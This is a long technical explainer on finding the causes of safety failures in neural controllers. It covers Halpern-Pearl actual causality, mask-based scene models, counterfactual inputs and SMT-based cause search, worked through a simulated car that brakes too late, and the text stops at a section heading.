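# Explaining why a neural controller violated a safety property: causal and counterfactual methods

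## The controller, the safety property and what counts as a cause

A neural controller is a trained neural network that maps what a machine senses to the action it takes next, such as steering a car, firing a lander's engine or moving a robot's arm. Training produces the network's rule for choosing actions as a large set of numbers, and engineers can seldom tell from those numbers why the network braked late in a particular run.

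When the machine breaks a safety requirement, in a simulator or on the road, engineers can use two families of methods to explain the failure from the record of what happened. In causal analysis, the engineer writes equations for a simplified version of the system and looks for the facts of the run that caused the failure. In counterfactual search, the engineer looks for the smallest change in the controller's input that would have led to a different action or outcome. Both take their definition of safety from the theory of program correctness and their definition of a cause from philosophy, where there are several competing definitions.

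### The loop, the trace and the property

A controller works in a closed loop with the physical system around it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) writes the loop as three equations. A sensor model h turns the state ξ of the system and its environment into an observation, z = h(ξ, env). The controller g turns the observation into an action, u = g(z). The physics f then determines how fast the state changes, ξ̇ = f(ξ, u, env), and the new state produces the next observation. Unlike an image classifier's labels, a controller's actions change what it will sense later, so a single bad decision can put the machine in a state from which no later decision can recover it. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run.

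A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines this formally. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. "Never hit an obstacle" is a safety property because nothing a car does after a collision can undo it. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, for instance that a robot reaches its charging station. A finite record of a run can't show that this requirement was violated, because the robot might still arrive.

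A requirement to reach a goal becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. If the robot must arrive within 100 seconds, a 100-second record without an arrival proves a violation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) lists two such

 properties among its examples: getting within ten feet of a goal in 100 seconds, and keeping a minimum separation between two aircraft. A controller can therefore violate a safety property by being too slow, even if the robot never collides with anything.

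Falsification is the search for a failing run. In the notation of Corso and colleagues, this means finding a sequence of disturbances x whose trajectory f(x) lies outside the property. Random trials are enough if failures are common. If failures are rare, engineers score each run by how close it came to a violation (for collisions, usually the smallest distance between the vehicle and the obstacle) and use an optimisation algorithm to lower the score. The search needs only a simulator, so it can be used on networks with millions of weights, which, as the survey notes, are generally too large for formal proof.

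### A car that brakes too late

A successful search ends with a trace in which the property plainly fails. A small invented example shows how little this explains.

A car approaches a barrier on a straight road at 14 m/s, starting 59.8 m away. Every 0.1 s its controller reads the measured distance and chooses between coasting at constant speed and braking at 4 m/s². The controller has learned to brake when the measured distance is 24 m or less. The sensor is accurate. The safety property is that the car never touches the barrier.

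At 14 m/s, the car needs 14²/(2 × 4) = 24.5 m to stop, and it travels 1.4 m between decisions. After 25 intervals it is 24.8 m from the barrier, still above the threshold, so it coasts. At the next decision it is 23.4 m away and brakes, but that is 1.1 m less than it needs to stop. The square of its speed at the barrier is 14² − 2 × 4 × 23.4 = 8.8, so it hits at about 3 m/s.

The trace of this run contains 54 decisions, 26 to coast and 28 to brake, followed by a collision. Several changes would have prevented the collision. Brakes of 4.2 m/s² would have stopped the car in 23.3 m. The car would also have stopped just in time if it had braked at 24.8 m, either because the threshold was 25 m or because that single decision was different. The trace does not show which of these was the reason, and the strength of the brakes and the threshold do not even vary within it. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour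 (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, say that explaining a violation also requires a proof that it would not have occurred without the supposed reason.

### Causes of one event, and the equations behind them

At 14 m/s this controller crashes the car from any starting distance, because it never starts braking more than 24 m from the barrier and the car needs 24.5 m to stop. Philosophers call this a claim about type causality, because it concerns a kind of situation. "The car hit the barrier because the controller coasted at 24.8 m" concerns one event, so it is a claim about actual causality, also called token causality. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts "smoking causes lung cancer" with the claim that thirty years of heavy smoking caused one man, David, to get cancer last year.

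Elimelech and colleagues choose actual causality for failure analysis. They argue that models of general causality come from statistics over many past cases and serve prediction, whereas the engineer must explain a single failure, possibly a very rare one. The analyst still needs general laws to work out what would have happened otherwise. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008; journal version 2005) argue that this is not circular, because the analyst uses general laws, such as the equations of physics, to find the causes of one event.

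Those laws take the form of a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that fix how each variable's value follows from the others. Some variables, called exogenous, get their values from outside the model, and a choice of those values is a context. The equations determine all the rest, the endogenous variables. For the braking car, let d(t) be the distance at decision t, v(t) the speed, and b(t) equal 1 if the controller brakes and 0 if it coasts. Until the car stops or touches the barrier,

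- b(t) = 1 if d(t) ≤ 24, and otherwise 0;
- v(t+1) = v(t) − 0.4 b(t);
- d(t+1) = d(t) − 0.1 v(t) + 0.02 b(t).

The context is d(0) = 59.8 and v(0) = 14. Each equation works from right to left, like an assignment in a computer program. The distance determines whether the controller brakes, but forcing the brakes on does not move the car to 24 m.

Halpern and Pearl mostly restrict themselves to models without feedback, in which no variable influences itself through others. Distance and braking affect each other in a closed loop, but a model of the loop still meets this restriction if it has separate variables for each decision, as above. The distance at one decision then affects the braking at that decision, which affects the distance at the next, so no variable influences itself.

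An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what its equation would give, and recomputes what follows. If we change b(25), the decision at 24.8 m, from 0 (coast) to 1 (brake), the car is 23.42 m from the barrier and travelling at 13.6 m/s at the next decision. The controller's own rule then keeps the brakes on, and the car stops 0.3 m short of the barrier. Under the but-for test, which courts also use, a fact is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, all else following its usual course. Coasting at 24.8 m is therefore a but-for cause of the collision.

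### Two stone-throwers and two arsonists

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when something else would have produced the same outcome. In a standard example from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his stone would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. The but-for test therefore implies that Suzy's throw didn't cause the bottle to shatter, which almost nobody accepts. Cases like this, in which one potential cause produces the outcome before another can, are called preemption.

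Suppose a second barrier stands 10 m behind the one the car struck. If an analyst deletes the first barrier and reruns the simulation, the car begins to brake 23.6 m before the second and hits it at about 2.7 m/s. The car hits a barrier either way, so by the but-for test the barrier it actually struck did not cause a collision.

The arsonist example raises a different problem. Two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. Neither match burns the forest before the other can. If only one match were removed, the forest would still burn, so neither is a but-for cause and the fire seems to have no cause. This is called overdetermination, and redundant faults in a machine have the same structure.

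### The Halpern-Pearl conditions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for idea and apply it under altered circumstances. Their definition exists in a version of 2001, a revision of 2005 and a further modification that Halpern proposed in 2015. In all of them, a set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, relative to a model and a context, if it meets three conditions:

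- **AC1.** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2.** Some other setting of X makes φ false under a permitted contingency, that is, while the analyst holds a set W of other variables at fixed values.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant facts from a cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire. The versions differ only in AC2, particularly in which contingencies the analyst may consider.

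Under the 2005 definition, the analyst may fix W at any values, including ones that never occurred. Almost anything would then count as a cause, so a second clause, AC2(b), adds a restriction. With X at its actual value, φ must still occur when any subset of W is set to the chosen values, even if the analyst also resets any of the variables outside W to their actual values.

The 2005 definition differs from the 2001 one in the words "any part of W". Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots. The 2001 definition tests the contingency only as a whole, with B shooting and C holding fire. The death then depends on A, so A counts as a cause even though the gun he loaded was never fired. The 2005 definition also requires the prisoner to die when C holds fire and B, as in fact, does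 not shoot. The prisoner lives in that case, so A does not count as a cause. The revision has a drawback, however. Under the 2001 definition, every actual cause is a single fact. The 2005 article carried this result over to the revised definition, but Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that it does not hold there.

Under the modified definition of 2015, the analyst may freeze variables only at the values they actually had. AC2(b) then holds automatically, so the definition omits it. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, and that any fact belonging to a cause under the modified definition is a cause by itself under both earlier ones. The converse fails, so the modified definition is the strictest of the three. It also takes the least computation to check.

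To identify Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, as a cause, the model needs variables for whose stone hits the bottle. Suzy's stone hits if she throws; Billy's hits if he throws and hers has not hit; the bottle shatters if either hits. Under the modified definition, the analyst holds "Billy's stone hits" at its actual value, no, and supposes that Suzy does not throw. The bottle then stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Holding variables at their actual values does not make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's stone hits whatever he does. Under the 2005 definition, the analyst can instead suppose that Billy does not throw, so that whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy alone. The corresponding argument for Billy fails AC2(b), because if Suzy does not throw and "Billy's stone hits" is reset to no, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

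The same reasoning applies to the two barriers. If we hold "the car hits the second barrier" at "no" and remove the first barrier, there is no collision, so only the first barrier, which the car struck, is a cause. These results depend on the extra variables. In a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, so no version of the definition distinguishes them. Halpern and Pearl conclude that a model of any case of preemption must include a variable whose value would have been different if the other candidate had caused the outcome.

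The versions give different results for the arsonists. Under the 2005 definition, each match is a cause, because the analyst may suppose that the other match was unlit. Under the modified definition, the analyst may not suppose this, because the other match was in fact lit. Only the two matches together are then a cause, and each is a part of it. (A measure called responsibility would give each match a score of one half.) Treating the matches as a joint cause seems more useful for repairing a machine, since an engineer who removes only one of two sufficient faults will see the failure again. It also distinguishes this fire from one that needed both matches, where each match is a cause under all versions.

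Which version is better is still partly a matter of intuition. Halpern supports his modification with the example of a lamp that has three switches, each with three positions, and lights when at least two switches agree. Two switches are at −1 and the third is at 1, so the lamp is on. The 2005 definition counts even the third switch as a cause of the light, because the analyst may imagine that another switch had agreed with it. The modified definition does not. A safety system that acts when two of three sensors agree could have the same form, and it would be awkward to blame its action on the sensor whose reading differed.

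The modified definition also misses a cause that Halpern wants to keep. In another of his examples, five people vote under a rule with two parts. If the first two voters agree, their choice wins, and if the other four all vote against the first voter, the first voter's choice still wins. In the example, the first two agree. Halpern's intuition is that both caused the result, but under the modified definition only the first did, unless the model includes variables that record which part of the rule applied. He concedes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of actual causality is the right one, and settles for showing that his is useful.

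Work on controllers has not settled on one version of the definition. The AC2(b) clause that Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour print fixes W as a whole, as the 2001 definition does. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) leaves out contingencies and requires that changing X alone changes the outcome. The variables in its basic model are the obstacles on a track and a single outcome. No obstacle depends on another, so freezing the remaining obstacles where they were makes no difference, and leaving out contingencies loses nothing compared with the 2015 definition.

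### Three kinds of answer

Someone who asks "Why did it fail?" may want an actual cause, a sufficient explanation or an input counterfactual, and these can differ for the same run.

An actual cause is a minimal set of facts of the run that meets the conditions above. The search for one starts from what happened and changes as little as possible until the failure goes away. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of scene elements that reproduces the same failure when all the others are removed, so the search for one starts from an empty scene. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated car on an obstructed track crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore does not prevent the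 crash. Removing both 1 and 3 does, although those two alone would not have produced it. An engineer who wants more failing runs to test against should keep 3, 5 and 6 and vary the rest. An engineer who wants to avoid the crash learns more from 1 and 3, which the paper calls a necessary explanation. In a model where obstacles are simply present or absent, a necessary explanation is an actual cause under the 2015 definition. On the road with one barrier, the sufficient explanation is just the barrier, which is correct but not useful.

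An input counterfactual is a changed controller input, as close as possible to the real one, under which the action or the outcome differs. For the decision at 24.8 m, it is a reading of 24.0 m, which would have made the controller brake and stop the car in time. The real reading was correct, so this counterfactual shows where the controller's rule switches to braking, not a fault in the sensor. The choice between asking for a different action and asking for a different outcome also matters, because a different action can still end in a collision. If the controller receives the same false reading of 24.0 m once, when the car is really 45.8 m away, it brakes for a tenth of a second. The car slows to 13.6 m/s, coasts, begins to brake again at 22.66 m and still hits the barrier at about 1.9 m/s.

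## Setting up the causal model of a failure

Before searching for the cause of a failure, an analyst has to decide which variables the search may change and which outcomes count as the same failure. Both decisions limit which causes the search can find. If the model of the braking car has no variable for brake strength, no search will find that weak brakes were a cause, even though brakes capable of 4.2 m/s² would have stopped the car.

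### What may be varied

In the equations for the car, the controller responds directly to the true distance d(t), and its threshold is a fixed number. The analyst needs a few more variables to ask about the sensor, the controller's rule or the scene. Let m be 1 if the barrier is on the road and 0 if it is not, let z(t) be the distance the sensor reports, and let θ be the threshold. Then

- z(t) = d(t) if m = 1, and otherwise the sensor's maximum reading;
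- b(t) = 1 if z(t) ≤ θ, and otherwise 0.

In the recorded run, m = 1 and θ = 24. The equations for speed and distance do not change. The analyst can now ask four questions about the same collision by varying b, θ, m or z.

Varying b means changing single actions to find which of the 26 decisions to coast would have prevented the collision if the car had braked instead. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour work at this level and trace safety violations to particular events. In a closed loop, the analyst also has to specify what happens after the changed decision. Suppose the car brakes for a tenth of a second when it is 45.8 m from the barrier. If the controller then follows its own rule, the car still hits the barrier at about 1.9 m/s. If the analyst replays the recorded decisions instead, the car starts its main braking at 24.02 m, where the rule would have coasted for one more interval. The recording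 ends while the car is still moving at 2.4 m/s, the controller takes over, and the car stops 0.9 m short of the barrier. Halpern's 2015 definition allows this replay as a contingency because the replay holds variables at their actual values, so a decision can be an actual cause without being a but-for cause.

Varying θ changes the controller's input-output mapping, so the analyst can ask which part of that rule led to the crash and what change to it would have prevented the crash. Unlike a change to a single action, a change to the rule applies whenever the same reading recurs, in this run or any other. The answer is useful to someone who can retrain or patch the network, though they must then check that the new rule causes no failures elsewhere. Few networks have a single threshold to adjust, so the analyst usually has to divide the possible inputs into regions and treat the response in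 each region as a variable.

The third question is whether the car would have crashed if an object in the scene, such as a barrier, had been absent. The answer is trivial on a road with one barrier, but on a track with a dozen obstacles it is useful to know which of them caused the crash.

The last question is how the sensed reading at some decision would have to differ for the car to brake, or to stop in time. This differs from asking where the barrier would have to stand, because a false reading changes only what the controller receives, whereas moving the barrier also changes where the car will hit it. The original equations had no separate variable for the reading, so they could not express the difference.

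Which question to ask depends largely on what the engineer can change. The maker of a controller can't clear public roads of barriers but can retrain the network. An engineer testing a supplier's controller in simulation can rearrange the track, but may have no access to the network's internals.

### Scene elements as switches

For the question about objects, Elimelech and colleagues adapted a causal model from work on image classifiers, where each pixel has a mask variable. A pixel keeps its original value if its mask is 1 and becomes black, a neutral value meant to remove its influence, if its mask is 0. In a driving scene, an obstacle's mask is 1 if the obstacle stands where it stood in the failing run and 0 if the analyst has removed it. Setting all the masks to 1 gives the original scene, and setting them all to 0 gives an empty track. The variable O is 1 if the new run ends in the same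 way as the original and 0 otherwise. The simulator, which the analyst treats as a black box, determines O from the masks.

A neutral value has to be neutral for the controller too. Removing an obstacle works well, because the result is a scene that could exist. For the braking car's distance sensor, zero would be a bad choice because it would mean the barrier is touching the bumper. The maximum reading is closer to meaning that nothing is there.

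Some features of a scene, such as the width of a track, have no neutral value. Elimelech and colleagues therefore separate elements from parameters. Elements, such as obstacles, are optional, and the system may observe them from only some of its states. Parameters are essential and affect the whole run. In their example, a simulated car with a laser scanner (lidar) drives along an obstructed track, and the parameters are the track's curve, range and width. The simulator also places obstacles relative to the track, so bending the track would move all of them, and a model with independent inputs can't represent this. The paper therefore holds the parameters at their original values. Every explanation depends on those values, so "obstacles 3, 5 and 6 caused the crash" means that they caused it on this particular track.

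The paper also argues that parameters should stay fixed in any case, because changing one could turn the crash into a different type of failure. This is convincing for the shape of the track, but less so for brake strength or road grip, which also act on the whole run. An engineer may well want to know whether 5% stronger brakes would have prevented this collision, and the mask model can't be used to find out.

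Switching obstacles on and off is also crude, because it can't distinguish a crash that the car would have avoided if one obstacle had stood slightly further left from a crash that only removing the obstacle could prevent. In their paper on continuous inputs, Yaacov and colleagues replace each mask with two coordinates for the obstacle's position across and along the track, and keep "absent" as an extra value. This changes the actual causes, because the analyst can now prevent the crash by moving an obstacle as well as by removing it. The definition of a sufficient explanation stays the same, since it returns obstacles to their real positions.

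An image classifier receives the whole image at once, but a car observes its surroundings gradually. Elimelech and colleagues point out that an obstacle can alter the car's path only by appearing in an observation, which alters a decision and then the rest of the run. If the car crashes early, obstacles near the end of the track could not have contributed to the crash. They therefore allow only observed elements in an explanation, and use the simulator to identify them.

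Unobserved obstacles stay in the model, however, because they can prevent a candidate from being an explanation. Suppose the analyst removes one observed obstacle to test whether the others are enough to reproduce the crash. The car takes a different path and instead crashes into an obstacle it never reached in the original run. The candidate then fails the test because of an obstacle that could not have been part of the explanation.

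This can happen only if the unobserved obstacles stay on the track during the test, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they do. Its definition of a sufficient explanation starts from an empty track and puts back only the candidates, and its faster search also tests candidates with every other obstacle removed. Its exhaustive search, however, removes and restores only the observed obstacles, so it tests whether the candidates are sufficient with the unobserved ones still in place. Testing with and without the unobserved obstacles can give different answers for the same scene, so an analyst should state which test she used.

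The rule about observed elements also assumes that the car senses whatever it hits. If the car hits an object in its sensor's blind spot, the object affects the outcome without affecting any observation, so the rule would exclude the object most important to the explanation.

### What counts as the same failure

The variable O compares a new run with the original, so the analyst has to define when two failures are the same. The simplest definition uses the verdict on the safety property, so any crash counts as the same failure.

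Elimelech and colleagues give an example from their simulator of how a plain pass/fail outcome can mislead. The car crashes before it has observed the third and fourth obstacles on the track. When they remove the second obstacle, the car still crashes, but it is a different crash. With a pass/fail outcome, removing the obstacle would seem to make no difference, and the remaining obstacles would count as an explanation, even though the crash they explain did not happen in the original run.

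The same thing happens with the braking car if a second barrier stands 10 m behind the first. If any collision counts as the failure, either barrier alone is a sufficient explanation, because the car hits whichever one it meets, and so the second barrier would explain a collision with the first.

At the other extreme, the analyst could require the whole trajectory to be the same. Elimelech and colleagues reject this because trajectories are continuous, so the slightest change in the input can alter them. No altered run would then count as the same failure, and no explanation would exist. That conclusion is slightly too strong for a deterministic simulator, where the unaltered scene always reproduces its own trajectory. An explanation would exist there, but it would include every obstacle that had shifted the car's path by a millimetre, which is hardly more useful than having no explanation.

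They solve this by grouping similar runs and counting each group as one type of failure. The user chooses the grouping. For the car on the track, they group crashes by the obstacle that the car hits. In the two later papers, Yaacov and colleagues express the grouping as a status function, which returns 1 for a successful run and −i for a crash on or close to obstacle i. O is then 1 when the new run has the same status as the original. On the road with two barriers, only the first barrier is now a sufficient explanation of the collision. The failure types partly serve the same purpose as the extra variables for Suzy and Billy, because they record which of two possible causes produced the outcome.

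Grouping by obstacle makes some results true by definition. A car can't hit an obstacle that isn't there, so the obstacle it struck will normally be in every sufficient explanation. In their work on necessary explanations, Yaacov and colleagues note that removing the struck obstacle clearly eliminates the original crash. Removing it may not make the car safe, however. Their definition requires only that the car no longer fail in the same way, and a crash into something else meets that condition. For example, if a car hits the first of two barriers and would hit the second with the first removed, the first is still a necessary explanation. An engineer who wants to prevent collisions should therefore use failure types to identify which crash she is explaining, and check any proposed remedy against the safety property itself.

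The grouping also ignores how bad a crash was. If the car had never braked, it would have hit the barrier at 14 m/s, and the grouping would count this as the same failure as the actual collision at 3 m/s. If severity matters, the analyst can divide the crashes further by impact speed. Failures without a collision, such as a robot that arrives too late, need a different grouping.

### Causes as slices of a trajectory

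The mask model has no variables for what happens during the run, but an extension of the Halpern-Pearl definition to continuous trajectories does. The analyst cuts the failing trajectory into slices, each covering one variable over one interval, such as the brake command from 1.0 s to 1.5 s. Each slice depends only on earlier ones, so the model has no loops.

A set of slices is a cause of the failure if it meets conditions modelled on AC1 to AC3. To test AC2, the analyst replaces the slices with others that give the same variables different values over the same intervals, and she may hold other variables at the values they actually took. A quantity that can't vary during a run, such as brake strength, can be replaced only for the whole run.

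For the braking car, the coasting between 1.0 s and 1.5 s is a cause under this definition. If the car brakes throughout that half-second, it slows to 12 m/s, needs only 18 m to stop, and the controller later brakes early enough to avoid the collision. Braking for only the first tenth of that half-second would not prevent the collision if the controller then followed its own rule. The length of the slices therefore affects which parts of the run the analyst identifies as causes.

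This approach can identify a variable and a time as the cause, and it can identify the brakes, whereas the mask model can identify only objects. But it requires more from the analyst, who has to write the equations that connect the variables and choose which variables are candidates, usually those she could change and would be willing to. Each additional candidate slows the search. She also sets a range for each variable to exclude absurd remedies, such as brakes a hundred times stronger than any real ones. The range can decide the result. The car has 23.4 m in which to stop. If she allows brakes of up to 4.1 m/s², it needs at least 23.9 m, so the brakes alone are not a cause. Raising the limit to 4.2 m/s² would let the car stop in time, which makes the brakes alone a cause.

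A range can still allow impossible alternatives. If speed is a candidate, the search may change it from 14 m/s to 10 m/s between one instant and the next. Both values are allowed, but no brakes could produce the jump, and a cause found this way would suggest an impossible repair. The search also considers only finitely many alternative trajectories. If it finds no cause, an alternative it didn't consider might still have prevented the failure. For the same reason, a set of slices that looks minimal may not be.

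The mask model avoids most of these problems, because the simulator replaces the handwritten equations and a scene with fewer obstacles is still possible. Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, compare analysing a handmade causal model to modelling a critical system in one formalism and then building it from scratch in another, which makes it hard to be sure that the model matches the system. An analyst who uses a simulator still has to trust that it matches the real machine.

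### What is lost with a single layer

The mask model reduces a run of many seconds to one step from a set of obstacles to an outcome. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate model would use more variables and layers to represent the order of events, and that computing explanations would then take much more work. Their rule about observed elements restores a little of the order by excluding obstacles that the car had not reached. The version with continuous positions still has only one layer of inputs and one outcome.

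The mask model's most serious omission is the path from the obstacle to the crash. Suppose a second car has a threshold of 30 m and worn brakes that manage only 3 m/s². It needs 32.7 m to stop from 14 m/s, so it also hits the barrier. The first car crashes because its controller brakes too late for sound brakes, and the second because its brakes are worn. The mask model gives the barrier as the explanation for both crashes. It can't distinguish a controller fault from a brake fault because it has no variables between the obstacle and the crash.

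A model built from on/off switches also omits duration. Gössler and colleagues describe a patient who receives an overdose of pain medication from an infusion pump. The pump may have run slightly faster than its setting, but whether this caused the overdose depends as much on how long the infusion lasted as on the rate. The pump's safety interlock should have stopped it when the patient's vital signs became dangerous. The interlock may have reacted too late because its algorithm was poor, or because the patient was unusually sensitive to the drug. A model with one switch for "pump too fast" and one for "interlock too slow" could show which switches change the outcome, but not how the dose built up or when it was still possible to intervene.

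Moving objects raise a similar difficulty. The obstacles on the simulated track stand still, so removing one doesn't move the others. In traffic, removing one car changes how the drivers behind it drive. A good simulator would reproduce this, and we could learn from the mask model that the removed car mattered, but not that its effect passed through another driver.

Adding layers has its own risk, because the causes can then depend on how the analyst writes the model. Gössler and colleagues show this with a lamp that lights when at least two of its three switches agree, where each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1. When two switches are at −1 and the third is at 1, Halpern's 2015 definition does not count the third as a cause. With three switches and three positions, it is logically equivalent to say that the lamp lights when at least one position is unused. But if the model includes a variable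 for whether each position is unused, the analyst may hold "position 1 is unused" at its actual value, false, while turning the third switch from 1 to 0. Every position then counts as in use, the lamp goes out, and the third switch becomes a cause. The mask model avoids this problem because it has no intermediate variables to hold fixed.

With any model, the analyst must decide how long the altered runs should last. Gössler and colleagues note that there may be no limit known in advance on how much of an altered run must be examined. In the recorded run, the braking car hits the barrier after 5.36 s. If it brakes for a tenth of a second at 45.8 m and then follows its own rule, it is still about 0.6 m from the barrier at 5.36 s and hits it roughly a quarter of a second later. An analyst who ended every run at 5.36 s would record this altered run as safe.

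## Finding the decision that caused the failure

The braking car coasted at steps 0 to 25. The most direct way to find the decision that caused its crash is to change each of these 26 decisions in turn.

### Changing one decision at a time

If the car brakes for a single step, it slows from 14 to 13.6 m/s and then needs 23.12 m to stop. The controller still begins its main braking only at a reading of 24 m or less, so the car stops in time if one of its readings falls between 23.12 m and 24 m. Because the car travels 1.36 m between decisions, its readings can skip that range, in which case it crashes.

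| Step changed to "brake" | Distance at that step | If the controller then follows its own rule | If the recorded decisions are replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.8 m | hits at 0.7 m/s | stops 1.30 m short |
| 10 | 45.8 m | hits at 1.9 m/s | stops 0.90 m short |
| 11 | 44.4 m | stops 0.86 m short | stops 0.86 m short |
| 25 | 24.8 m | stops 0.30 m short | stops 0.30 m short |

When the controller follows its own rule, changing any one of steps 11 to 25 prevents the collision, but changing any one of steps 0 to 10 does not, so 15 single decisions are but-for causes. Braking at two separate steps slows the car to 13.2 m/s, and it then needs only 21.78 m to stop, which makes the band too wide to skip over. Changing any two of steps 0 to 10 therefore prevents the collision, which adds 55 pairs of decisions as joint causes.

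Coasting at 44.4 m was no worse a decision than coasting at 45.8 m. In both places the car had about 20 m more than it needed. The results differ only because braking at step 11 shifts a later reading to 23.98 m, just inside the band, whereas with braking at step 10 the reading misses the band by 2 cm. In a closed loop, a single-step test can pick out a decision merely because changing it shifts the timing of later decisions.

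If the analyst replays the recorded decisions instead, this effect disappears, but each of the 26 changes prevents the crash. All 26 decisions to coast are then actual causes under Halpern's 2015 definition, including the one at 59.8 m. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) uses this kind of replay for real-time systems, where requirements have deadlines. It keeps all recorded events fixed except the suspected causes, whose action or delay can change. Either a wrong command or a late one can therefore be a cause.

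### Choosing among many causes

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour aim to find "the earliest bad decision" by a controller. One short run had 15 single-decision causes, so that phrase needs a definition. Researchers who study agents built on language models (programs that carry out a task in many steps, usually by calling software tools) have the same problem, and some of their definitions from 2026 also apply to a car.

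*Who Broke the System?* (2026) formally defines the decision that caused the failure as the earliest one that, if replaced with the ideal action, turns failure into success. After each replacement, the rest of the run is re-simulated under the same policies (rules for choosing actions). If braking counts as ideal at every step, the answer for the car is step 11. But the definition assumes an oracle that supplies the ideal action, and a good driver would also have coasted at 44.4 m. If the oracle is a driver who brakes only when she must, she disagrees with the controller only at step 25, so the answer becomes step 25.

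*SearchAuditor* (2026), which concerns agents that search for information, instead defines the critical step as the earliest decision that establishes the mechanism of the failure. Correcting that decision must also leave success attainable "under competent continuation". For the car this again suggests step 25, when it coasted at 24.8 m, because that was the last step at which a better controller could have taken over and stopped in time.

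Which definition is more useful depends on the repair. An engineer who wants to know what one override would have achieved with this network still in control should keep the network fixed. For designing an emergency brake, competent continuation seems the better assumption, because it gives the last moment at which the brake could still work. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), a method for questioning a car's decisions with a logical solver, usually relies on the investigator to choose the moment from prior understanding of the case. That is reasonable after an accident at a known junction, but it requires the investigator to assume part of the answer.

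Randomness complicates all of these tests, since a changed run may succeed by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore replays the run several times and scores the diagnosis by the fraction of replays that succeed. Each replay resets the agent's environment to its exact state before the suspected step, executes the proposed replacement for that step, and lets the agent continue without further intervention. An analyst could run the same test on a controller in any simulator that can restore a saved state.

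*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) draws a new action from the agent's own random policy, so the analyst doesn't have to propose a replacement, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. For steps that interact, it estimates Shapley values, which are a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method would find no fault in the braking car, because the car's controller is deterministic and would coast at 24.8 m on every redraw.

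### The conditions, written over a set of runs

The method of Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour can work from runs that already exist, such as a log of tests, and so needs no simulator during the search. They restate the Halpern-Pearl conditions as conditions on a set of runs. Let φe stand for the failure and φc for the candidate cause. Each is a statement that is true or false of the system's state at a given moment, such as "the car is coasting at 24.8 m". The variables fall into two groups: Z, those on the causal path from cause to failure, and W, all the others. Then φc is a cause of φe if

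- **AC1:** some run τ contains the cause and, later, the failure;
- **AC2(a):** some run τ′ never contains either, and differs from τ in at least one variable;
- **AC2(b):** every run τ″ that agrees with τ on Z, differs from τ on W, and contains the cause with no failure before it also goes on to fail.

In symbols, with ◇ for "eventually", □ for "always" and U for "until":

- AC1: ∃τ. τ ⊨ ¬φe U (φc ∧ ◇φe)
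- AC2(a): ∃τ′. τ′ ⊨ □(¬φc ∧ ¬φe) ∧ (τ ≢Z τ′ ∨ τ ≢W τ′)
- AC2(b): ∀τ″. (τ″ ⊨ ¬φe U φc ∧ τ ≡Z τ″ ∧ τ ≢W τ″) → τ″ ⊨ ◇φe

Together, the conditions have the form "there exists a run, there exists another run, and for all runs". The first run is the failing one (AC1), and the second is the counterfactual (AC2(a)). The condition on all runs, AC2(b), is meant to check that the cause is still sufficient for the failure when circumstances off the causal path change.

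A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can search for a φc that meets all three. Such a solver decides whether some choice of values makes a logical formula with arithmetic true and, if so, returns the values. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour use the solver Z3 and encode the cause as a function with no fixed meaning. Z3 fills in that function, so it finds the cause rather than only checking a guess.

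The difficulty is the number of runs. In their experiments, the time the plain search needs grows exponentially as the log gets larger. They reduce the work by treating the two kinds of condition differently. For a "there exists" condition, a sample of the log is enough if the search succeeds, because a run in the sample is also in the log. A "for all" condition has to cover every run, so a sample won't do. It can, however, be tested on a coarser model that merges similar states. That model allows every original run and perhaps some that never happened, and whatever is true of all of them is true of the originals. The resulting loop has four steps:

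1. Take a fraction α of the runs as a sample.
2. Look in the sample for a cause φc, a failing run and a counterfactual run that satisfy AC1 and AC2(a). If there are none, increase α and try again.
3. Build the coarser model by merging states that lie less than a distance β apart.
4. Test AC2(b) on this model. If it holds, return φc. If not, remove merged states that match no real state and test again.

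A larger α makes each search slower but makes success in step 2 more likely. A larger β merges more states and leaves a smaller model. If the braking car's state consists of its distance and speed, its states at steps 25 and 26 are 1.4 apart. Any β above 1.4 would then merge them, although the controller coasts in one and brakes in the other. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour therefore forbid merging states that lead to different outcomes, and they prove that, under such a restriction, any cause the loop returns is also a cause in the full set of runs. The loop may still miss a cause or never finish.

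### Mountain Car, Lunar Lander and an F-16

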